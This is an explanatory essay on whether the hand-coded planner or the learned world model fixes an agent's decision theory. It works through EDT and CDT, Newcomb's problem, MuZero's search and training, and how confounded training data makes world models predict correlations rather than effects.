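# Whether the Planner or the Learned World Model Sets an Agent's Decision Theory

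## Decision theories, planners and learned world models

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their outcomes. In both of its main schools, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The two schools differ over which probabilities to use. Philosophers have debated this since the 1960s, mostly with human choosers in mind. Some AI agents now calculate expected utility explicitly. People write the search code, which compares consequences predicted by a neural network trained on data. Such an agent uses one kind of probability or another, even if its designers never considered which.

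Google DeepMind's *Mctx* is a software library for building agents of this kind. It contains tree searches, which explore possible sequences of actions branch by branch. One of them is the search from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games without access to their rules. The user supplies the networks. According to the quick-start guide, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the user must write a function called recurrent_fn that takes an action and an encoded state and returns the network's predictions for the next step. The search calls this function many times with different actions and compares the results.

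Each call amounts to the question "what happens if the agent does *a*?", which can be read in two ways. It can mean what usually follows *a*, including things that are correlated with *a* but not caused by it. It can also mean what would follow if something outside the situation set the action to *a*, independently of whatever normally leads the agent to choose it. The function takes an action and returns numbers on either reading, so its form doesn't show which reading the numbers fit.

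### Policies, rewards and planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its behaviour through trial and error. Its policy is its rule for selecting actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is usually the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted.

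Model-based reinforcement learning adds a model of the environment, which the agent can consult without acting. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field and find that most work uses forward models, which take a state and an action and predict the next state. Learning one is ordinary supervised learning from recorded transitions. In the simplest case the learner keeps a table of counts and estimates the probability that state s′ follows action a in state s as

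T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a, s′) counts how often s′ followed a in s, and n(s, a) counts how often the agent took a in s at all. A neural network takes the place of the table when there are too many states to count. The estimate is an observed frequency. Whether it also measures the effect of the action depends on how the actions in the data came about.

Planning means using a model to work out what to do. Moerland and colleagues stress that a planner has reversible access to the environment. Unlike an agent acting in the world, it can return to the same state in the model and try a different action. When planning at decision time, the agent runs such trials before each real action, takes the action that did best, observes the result and plans again. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes model-based reinforcement learning as separating learning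 the models from the decision-theoretic planning that uses them.

Here, "planner" means the hand-written procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted consequences and picks one, and "world model" means the trained network that makes the predictions. People also use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model need not reproduce the whole scene, and some predict only rewards and values.

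### Expected utility under a supposition

Write u(o) for the utility of an outcome o. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = Σ_o P_a(o) · u(o)

where P_a(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent takes a. The agent picks the action with the highest V.

Even in everyday cases, the probability of an outcome has to vary with the act being considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to use the same probability of passing for both options. Decision theorists disagree about how that probability should vary with the act.

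Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, calls the rule that turns the agent's ordinary probabilities P into P_a a supposition function. He requires only that P_a be a probability distribution and that it give probability 1 to the agent's taking a. He credits the idea to James Joyce, who made evidential and causal decision theory special cases of a single theory. Joyce (1999), in the chapter *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs* of his book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the two schools agree about what makes an outcome valuable but differ over what it is to suppose that one performs an act. Evidential theorists suppose it in the indicative mood, treating the act as information about the world, while causal theorists suppose it in the subjunctive, treating the act as a possible cause. For example, if a barometer's needle is at "low", rain is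 likely, but if someone were to push the needle to "low", rain would be no more likely than before.

Joyce also proved a general representation theorem, which starts from constraints on an agent's preferences and derives probabilities and utilities that fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his theorem yields EDT or CDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula. Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore not enough to determine which theory it follows.

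EDT uses ordinary conditional probability:

P_a(o) = P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

CDT comes in several versions. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if he performed each act. They therefore set P_a(o) to the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do a, then o would happen". This works when there is a fact about which outcome each act would bring, but there may be no such fact when the outcome depends on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives the example of a $1 bet on a coin toss, offered for $100. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both count as false and get probability zero. The bet's value is then zero, so it ranks no worse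 than declining, even though it loses at least $99 either way.

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 paper, avoids the difficulty by building the causal information into the states of the world. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what it does now. The agent is unsure which K is true, and Lewis averages over them:

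P_a(o) = Σ_K P(K) · P(o | a, K)

EDT's conditional probability expands over the same hypotheses in the same way, except that P(K | a) replaces P(K). An evidential agent, unlike a causal one, lets the act it is considering change its beliefs about how outcomes depend on acts. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's when every act has a determinate outcome and outcomes include everything the agent cares about. For AI, the most convenient version of CDT replaces counterfactuals with operations on a causal graph.

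### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use one with three nodes: a hidden state s, the agent's action a, and the outcome, which they call the percept, e. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e, and from a to e. The hidden state therefore influences both what the agent does and what it gets. The joint probability splits into one factor per node:

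P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents setting a variable from outside. To compute the effect of do(a), one deletes the factor P(a | s), because the hidden state no longer has any say in the action, and fixes the action at a in the factors that remain. Summing over s then gives the interventional probability. Ordinary conditioning keeps the deleted factor and uses it to infer something about s:

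P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a)

P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

CDT in this form sets P_a to P(e | do(a)), and EDT sets it to P(e | a). The hidden state s serves as Lewis's dependency hypothesis, and the theories again differ in that CDT uses P(s) where EDT uses P(s | a).

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory with an agent deciding whether to pet a kitten, where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. To put numbers on their case, suppose that 20% of agents carry the parasite, and that 90% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers pet the kitten. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility and having the parasite subtracts 10. The share of carriers is 0.18 / 0.58, or about 31%, among agents who pet, and 0.02 / 0.42, or about 5%, among those who refrain. EDT therefore values petting at 1 − 3.1 = −2.1 and refraining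 at −0.5, so an EDT agent leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent treats petting as an intervention, which leaves the chance of infection at 20%. It values petting at 1 − 2 = −1 and refraining at −2, so it pets the kitten.

Subtracting one formula from the other shows when the theories agree:

P(e | a) − P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s [P(s | a) − P(s)] · P(e | s, a)

The two calculations give the same result if the action carries no information about the hidden state, so that P(s | a) = P(s), or if the hidden state does not affect the outcome once the action is given. They also agree if the agent can see s, because its action then tells it nothing more about s. Even when none of these conditions holds, the terms can cancel by coincidence.

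Much of AI research falls within these conditions. Everitt and colleagues observe that in chess, Go and video games, the environment has no information about the agent apart from its moves, and it is usually clear what P_a should be. Zhu follows standard notation in writing both the environment's true dynamics and the learned forward model as the probability of the next state given the current state and action. When the state includes everything relevant, this expression is both a conditional probability and a description of the action's effects. When the state omits something relevant, the two differ but are still written the same way.

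The two quantities also require different data. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that one can estimate EDT's probabilities just by watching similar agents in the same problem and recording their choices and outcomes. For CDT, one would have to assign the actions at random from outside the system, so that nobody who predicts the agents' behaviour could have anticipated the assignment.

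### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

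| | Forecast: opaque box alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars. Conditioning on the choice, as EDT does, gives

V(opaque box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

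so the agent takes one box. Under CDT the choice cannot alter the forecast. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets out the calculation, which needs only a single probability p that the million is already in the box:

V(opaque box) = 1,000,000p

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the choice. EDT's choice does depend on that accuracy, and with these stakes it favours taking the single box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

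Causal theorists argue from dominance, since both boxes together contain more than one whether or not the money is in the box. Lewis describes the one-boxer as "managing the news" about something he cannot control. Evidential theorists reply that one-boxers tend to become millionaires and two-boxers do not. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrational people. Philosophers were still divided in a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, with 31.4% favouring taking both boxes and 21.3% favouring taking one.

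The case is less far-fetched for software than for people, because a predictor may be able to read or run an AI's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, two runs of the same program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each run does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. EDT favours cooperating, because that is evidence that the copy cooperates too. CDT favours defecting, because neither run's choice affects the other's.

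### Which component supplies the supposition?

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked how decision theories map onto AI designs and found that one agent can contain two of them. He considered an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. Both the overseer, when computing expected utility, and the agent, when maximising the score, can either condition on the action or intervene on it. Whose theory determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer observes. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made in Newcomb's problem, the action provides no further information, and the agent's theory determines the behaviour. If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's theory does. Oesterheld assumed that the agent already had a model of the world and followed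 one theory or the other. He left open which theory, if any, describes actual reinforcement learning algorithms.

A planner and its world model invite the same treatment. A planner built on the formula for V(a) does settle one thing by itself, since it commits the agent to having some supposition function, and Elga proved that this rules out a combination of choices that many causal theorists want. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold, and let the agent think D more likely than not. Let H be the claim that the state of the world in 1900, taken together with those laws, entails that the agent now raises its hand. Elga considers two bets:

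- Raising the hand wins if D is true, and keeping it down wins if D is false. Since D is probably true, the agent should apparently raise its hand.
- The agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping its hand down. H concerns the distant past, so the dominance argument from Newcomb's problem favours keeping the hand down.

To get the answer to the bet on H right for prizes of every size, H must be at least as probable supposing the hand down as supposing it up. If the hand is up and D is true, H is true as well; if the hand is down, H can be true only where D is false. These facts give a chain:

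P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

The bet on D, however, requires P_up(D) to be greater than P_down(not D). No supposition function meets both requirements, so training could not make a planner of this form choose as the causal theorist wants in both bets with the same P_a.

The planner's formula leaves open which theory in the family the agent follows, and the family includes more than EDT and CDT. Kment, for instance, proposes that agents use evidential reasoning on the assumption that facts beyond their influence determine what they do, use causal reasoning on the opposite assumption, and average the two results. A learned network could also return numbers that match no theory anyone has defended.

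The question is about an agent whose planner ranks actions by V(a) and gets its predictions from a trained world model. Does the planner or the world model determine whether P_a equals P(o | a), P(o | do(a)) or something else? With that component held constant, could changing the other one change P_a?

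## Which parts of a MuZero-style agent are coded and which are learned

To change the planner or the world model while holding the other constant, we need to know where one ends and the other begins. AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go, used a simulator in which people had coded the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways AlphaZero's search used those rules: to work out the position after a move, to find the available moves, and to stop when the game was over. MuZero uses a learned model for all three, and consults the real environment only for the legal actions at the start of each search.

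Replacing the simulator with a learned model matters for decision theory. A simulator puts the piece on the square regardless of why the program considered the move, so the position it returns is the effect of that move, and the supposition is an intervention by construction. A learned model's output depends on its training, so it isn't guaranteed to be the effect of the move.

### One decision

MuZero's world model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

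s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰, a long list of numbers. In Atari games, its input is the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p and a value v, which estimates the return from that point on. The search uses p as its policy prior to choose which actions to try first.

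Before each real action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is s⁰, and each branch represents an action. For every action a at every hidden state s, the code stores how many times the search has tried it, N(s, a), its average result, Q(s, a), and the network's outputs. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages.

In the selection stage, the code starts at the root and keeps taking the action with the highest score under a formula known as pUCT:

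score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · [√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))] · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

P(s, a) is the prior, N(s) is the total number of times the search has tried any action from s, and the constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions with a high prior and few visits. In small searches the last bracket stays very close to 1.25.

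Selection ends at an action whose consequences are not yet in the tree. In the expansion stage, the code calls g once for the reward and the next hidden state, calls f once for the value and the prior there, and adds a new node. The backup stage then retraces the path. For each action on it, the code computes a return G, which is the sum of the predicted rewards from that action onwards plus the value predicted at the end, with later terms discounted. It folds G into the running average and adds 1 to the count:

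Q(s, a) ← [N(s, a) · Q(s, a) + G] / [N(s, a) + 1]

In games where rewards can have any size, the code also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1.

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The code then chooses an action from the visit counts at the root:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

A low temperature T concentrates probability on the most-visited action. In Atari, T fell from 1 to 0.25 during training. At evaluation, the practice is to always take the most-visited action (*Finding the Time to Think*, 2026).

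### Six simulations with two actions

Suppose a one-player game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The agent can go left, which the network gives a prior of 0.6, or right, with a prior of 0.4. The returns in the table are made up, and the scores are calculated from the formula. The code does not scale Q.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Action tried | Return G | Result |
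|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.5 | left: Q = 0.5, N = 1 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.500 | left | 0.1 | left: Q = 0.3, N = 2 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.707 | right | 0.6 | right: Q = 0.6, N = 1 |
| 4 | 0.733 | 1.033 | right | 0.8 | right: Q = 0.7, N = 2 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.033 | right | 0.7 | right: Q = 0.7, N = 3 |
| 6 | 0.859 | 0.980 | right | 0.7 | right: Q = 0.7, N = 4 |

Left and right tie in the first simulation, and the code breaks the tie in favour of left. The second simulation also goes left and reaches a poor position one step deeper. This lowers left's average, so the search tries right for the first time. Right then scores well enough to stay ahead, and the final counts are 2 for left and 4 for right. With T = 1, the agent goes right two times in three. With T = 0.25, it goes right about 94% of the time, because the counts are raised to the fourth power, which gives 16 and 256.

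The priors and returns came from the network, and the rest is arithmetic that people coded. If the network had returned 0.1 for right in the third simulation, and later calls had repeated each action's average, the counts would have been reversed, with four for left and two for right, without any change to the code. The code would also have been the same whether 0.6 was the agent's win rate in recorded games where it went right, or the win rate it would have if a coin toss sent it right.

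### What the networks learn to predict

MuZero learns from its own play. Training picks a moment t in a stored game, encodes the observations with h, and runs g forward for K = 5 steps using the actions that the agent really took. It then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the loss

Loss(θ) = Σ_k [ E_reward(k) + E_value(k) + E_policy(k) ] + c‖θ‖²

For each step k from 0 to K, the three error terms in brackets measure how far the predicted reward, value and policy are from their targets. The target for the reward is the observed reward u, the target for the policy is the search's visit distribution π, and the target for the value is a return z. In board games z is the final result. In Atari it is

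z_t = u_{t+1} + γ·u_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1)·u_{t+n} + γ^n·ν_{t+n}

with n = 10, where γ is the discount factor and ν is the search's own estimate of the value n steps later. The last term of the loss keeps the network's weights θ small.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the quantity that v approximates as a conditional expectation:

v_t^k ≈ E[u_{t+k+1} + γ·u_{t+k+2} + … | o₁, …, o_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k}]

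The bar stands for ordinary conditioning on the actions that occurred, as in P(o | a). No term in the loss measures what would have followed if something else had set the actions. The two readings agree in most board games, but *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how they can differ inside MuZero's search when the environment is random.

The coded search also affects training. The policy is trained to match the search's visit counts, the value targets include the search's value estimates, and the search selects the moves in the training games. With a different planner, the networks would have trained on different games. Changing the planner therefore leaves the world model unchanged only if the change is made after training ends.

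### Models that need not depict the world

MuZero's model is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, not observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state only has to yield the right predictions of these. It does not have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct a screen image. If two corridors differ in colour but lead to the same rewards, one hidden state can represent both.

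The name for this property is value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the definition, which comes from earlier work by Grimm and others. Let v be any estimate of how good each state is. A Bellman update revises v by looking one step ahead under a policy π:

(B_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of value estimates, if applying k Bellman updates to any of those estimates under any of those policies gives the same result in the model as in the environment. As k goes to infinity, the initial estimate stops mattering, and the model only has to give every policy in the set its true value. If it does this for all deterministic policies, planning with the model is guaranteed to find the best policy.

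Whether a value-equivalent model gives the right action values depends heavily on which policies it must be value-equivalent for. In the kitten example, 58% of agents pet the kitten. EDT valued petting at −2.1 and refraining at −0.5, while CDT valued them at −1 and −2. Weighted by how often the agents take each action, both pairs average −1.42, which is the true average. A model could therefore return either pair and be value-equivalent for the policy that produced the data. Only CDT's pair is right for the policy "always pet", whose true value is −1.

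MuZero's loss does not guarantee value equivalence even for a small set of policies. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses like MuZero's, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. It also finds that a deterministic model can be enough to predict accurate values, though learning a calibrated stochastic model still has advantages.

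*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined what the hidden states contain. The team trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The decoder did worse on Atari, and in Breakout it failed to show the ball even before any imagined step. In Gomoku, the search also continued past the end of the game, into positions where White completes a row after Black has already won. The decoded boards there were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten more steps. A MuZero agent facing Newcomb's problem would likewise need only a number for each action, not a picture of the predictor or the boxes.

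### Where the code ends

DeepMind's pseudocode for a later version of the algorithm, *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), shows which parts are coded and which are learned. The functions that select a branch, compute its score, back up the result and pick the final action are complete, and each takes only a few lines. The network's functions have placeholder bodies because training supplies their content. The representation function, for example, returns an empty list.

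In MuZero, people coded:

- the branching over candidate actions and the number of simulations
- the pUCT formula, with its constants
- the discounting and averaging of returns
- the maximising, both inside the tree and in the final choice

Training supplies the transitions between hidden states, the rewards, the values and the policy prior. The value network also learns to average over chance events, because it trains on many games in which those events turn out differently. The coded search therefore doesn't compute V(a) = Σ_o P_a(o) · u(o) from learned probabilities. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same hidden state, and the search averages only over different continuations of the agent's own plan. The search uses the expected utility that the value network outputs, with no separate P_a(o) to inspect or correct. A programmer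 could add code to adjust the numbers before the search compares them, but MuZero contains none.

Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022), makes the probabilities explicit by splitting each transition in two. The action first leads to an afterstate, such as a backgammon board after a player has moved and before the next roll of the dice. A chance outcome c then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The tree therefore has decision nodes, where the code picks an action by pUCT, and chance nodes, where it samples c from a learned distribution Pr(c | afterstate). Over many simulations, the code averages over outcomes, using the network's probabilities as weights.

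In the games DeepMind tried, those probabilities were good. The learned distribution for backgammon had 21 possible outcomes, one for each distinct roll of two dice, and the one for Go had only one. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that the agent averaged about 510,000 points in that sliding-tile game, comparable to other learning programs. A dice roll is independent of the player's reasons for moving, so these games cannot show which kind of probability the network learned. Pr(c | afterstate) takes the place of P_a(o) in the formula for V(a). It may vary with the action, and training does not limit that variation to what the action causes.

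Many latent world models from 2026 come with a simpler planner. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train a 15-million-parameter model on recorded images and actions, without any rewards. An encoder turns each image into a vector z, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and the action. The loss is

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second keeps the vectors spread out. Without it, the encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point. A predictor that minimises squared error returns the average of the vectors that followed such an action in the data, which is again a conditional expectation.

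The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planning code scores each action sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the goal's vector. The code searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the smallest distances, fits a new sampling distribution to them, and repeats. The agent carries out the first few actions and then plans again. The design has no value network or policy prior, and the same planner can work with many models. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a single cross-entropy planner with several families of models.

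| Part of the decision | MuZero | Stochastic MuZero | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows an action | learned | learned | learned |
| Probabilities of chance outcomes | implicit in learned values | learned and explicit | none; one average prediction |
| Utility | learned rewards and values | learned rewards and values | coded distance between learned vectors |
| Which actions to consider first | learned prior in a coded formula | learned prior in a coded formula | coded random sampling |
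| Picking the best | coded | coded | coded |

All three designs use the network to predict an action's consequences. This is the only item in the table on which EDT and CDT differ.

### How much of the choice the search makes

The policy prior, which the table lists as a guide to the search, can determine the action on its own. If the priors in the two-action example are 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right, and left's average stays at 0.3, the pUCT formula first selects right in simulation 55. An agent with the Atari budget of 50 simulations would never call the model on right, and would go left even if the model would have predicted a certain win for right. During training, the code mixes random noise into the priors at the root, which makes the search less likely to miss an action in this way.

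In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much the search contributes by switching it on and off at different points across eight tasks. These included Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated bodies that the agent had to control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy was at 0% and full MuZero was at 100%.

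| Where the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both during training, but not at test time | 90.3% |
| Both during training, and at test time | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy network had learned most of what search could add. In a separate comparison, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points, and only small-board Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) benefited strongly. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen the same contrast a year earlier. Their Go player kept improving when it searched a hundred times longer than in training, while in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations and the policy network played well without search.

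These percentages measure scores, not how often the agent makes the same decision. An agent could earn 90% of the score yet choose differently in the few situations that matter for decision theory. Still, a policy network that imitates earlier searches will tend to reproduce their choices, including any that came from evidential or causal predictions. Removing the planner at test time would probably leave most of the agent's behaviour unchanged in familiar situations.

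Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed even when they replaced the learned dynamics with the environment's own simulator, so errors in predicting the next state cannot have been the whole cause. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five steps of this search amount to trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest value. This performed much worse than following the policy network alone, which Hamrick and colleagues attribute to unreliable value estimates for actions the agent rarely takes.

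He and colleagues tested that explanation in 2023. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, all in deterministic versions where the agent sees the full state. For the agent's own policy, the model's predicted returns were nearly exact over short horizons and less accurate over longer ones. The team then listed every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, clearly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

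They next measured how well the agents could plan with such models. To isolate the learned dynamics, they replaced the value network with estimates from random play inside the model. With equal priors on all actions, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, planning beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, they also found that the model made smaller errors on the simulated trajectories when the prior guided the search. The prior learns to match what the agent does, so it keeps the search among actions for which the model has data.

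Newcomb's problem requires comparing the agent's usual action with one it may hardly ever take. The policy prior may keep the search from using the model to evaluate the rare action, and if the search does use it, the model's predictions are least reliable for that action. This makes it harder to identify the agent's decision theory.

More search does not reliably repair the model's errors either. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, averaging several predicted values along an imagined line of play was much more accurate than using a single one, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, where the predictions erred consistently in one direction, averaging made no difference. Playing strength similarly rose with the number of simulations in Go and Gomoku, stayed flat in Pong, and fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search used thousands of simulations. If a network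 consistently predicts what usually accompanies an action instead of what the action causes, that error is also systematic, and averaging will not reduce it.

Work from 2026 on other world models has similar results. *Slot-MPC* (2026), whose model represents a scene as separate objects, finds that planning at test time clearly improves on the learned policy in complex robot tasks but adds little or nothing in some others. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports a stronger version of He's result. When the planner searched freely over actions, every model's success rate fell to between 3% and 8%, because the planner exploited errors in the predicted dynamics. When it searched only over actions that a learned policy would generate, two of the models did better than their policies alone. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) restricts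 its tree search by design to the candidates that a prior modelled on past behaviour ranks highest.

The coded part can also matter more than Hamrick's scores suggest. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) describes an agent whose planner is itself a trained network. Replacing that network with a cross-entropy search on the same learned representation cut average success to 69.3%. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) froze a world model and kept the cost function and the number of simulated plans the same. The original cross-entropy planner drew every small movement independently and failed. A version that drew one decision for each step of the model and held it for the whole step reached the goal. The new code changed the set of plans the agent compared, but the predictions for any given plan stayed the same, and so did P_a for every a.

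## When a learned model predicts correlations instead of effects

A MuZero-style planner gets P_a from a network trained on recorded experience. The behaviour policy, which chose the recorded actions, usually based its choices on other factors. If those factors also affected the outcome, the network's conditional prediction (what usually followed an action) can be quite different from the interventional prediction (what would follow if the action were set from outside). Using a larger network or more data of the same kind does not remove this difference.

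### What perfect training produces

Suppose a network receives inputs x and an action a, and outputs a probability M(y | x, a) for each outcome y. A common training loss is −log M(y | x, a) for the outcome that occurred. Averaged over the distribution P that the behaviour policy and the environment generate together, this loss splits into two parts:

E[−log M(y | x, a)] = H(y | x, a) + E[KL(P(· | x, a) ‖ M(· | x, a))]

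The conditional entropy H measures how unpredictable the outcome is and does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true conditional ones, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A flexible enough network with unlimited data and perfect optimisation therefore learns M(y | x, a) = P(y | x, a). Under a squared-error loss, like LeWorldModel's, it instead predicts the mean of that distribution.

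To see what this conditional probability contains, let w stand for anything that affects the outcome and that the model doesn't see, like the parasite in the kitten example. The conditional prediction weights each w by P(w | x, a). If π(a | x, w) is the behaviour policy, which may have seen w, Bayes' rule gives these weights as

P(w | x, a) = P(w | x) · π(a | x, w) / Σ_w′ P(w′ | x) · π(a | x, w′)

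The behaviour policy appears in this formula, so two perfectly trained models of the same environment can differ if their training data came from different policies. The interventional prediction uses the weights P(w | x) instead, so it does not depend on the policy.

### When the two predictions agree

If the policy ignored w, then π(a | x, w) is the same for every w and cancels from the fraction. That leaves P(w | x, a) = P(w | x), and the conditional prediction equals the interventional one. The model's inputs then screen the action off from the other causes of the outcome, so once x is known, the action gives no further information about them. If the policy used w and w affected the outcome, then w is a confounder.

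Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states the condition in the language of potential outcomes. Let Y(a) be the outcome that action a would produce. Conditional exchangeability requires Y(a) to be independent of the action taken, given x. Consistency requires the observed outcome to be Y(a) whenever the agent took a. The equality follows in two steps, by exchangeability and then by consistency:

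P(Y(a) = y | x) = P(Y(a) = y | x, a) = P(y | x, a)

A third condition, positivity, requires that the policy that generated the data sometimes took every action the planner will consider. If it never took an action, the data don't determine the prediction for that action.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of steering a boat while a hidden current pushes it. A model predicts from a camera image where each heading leads. If an autopilot chose the headings in the training data based on the same images, perhaps with some random variation, the model learns the effect of each heading averaged over the currents. But if a skipper who could feel the current chose them, and steered north mostly when the current ran north, the model's prediction for "north" includes the push of a northward current. A planner that uses this prediction will overestimate how far north the boat will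 get.

The problem may not be detectable from the records. Yu describes a demonstrator who sees a coin toss hidden from the model and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. The outcome copies the action in one environment and the coin in another. Both environments produce exactly the same data, in which action and outcome always match, so no learning method can tell them apart from these records alone. But if an outside intervention sets the action to 1, the outcome is certain to be 1 in the first environment and has only an even chance of being 1 in the second.

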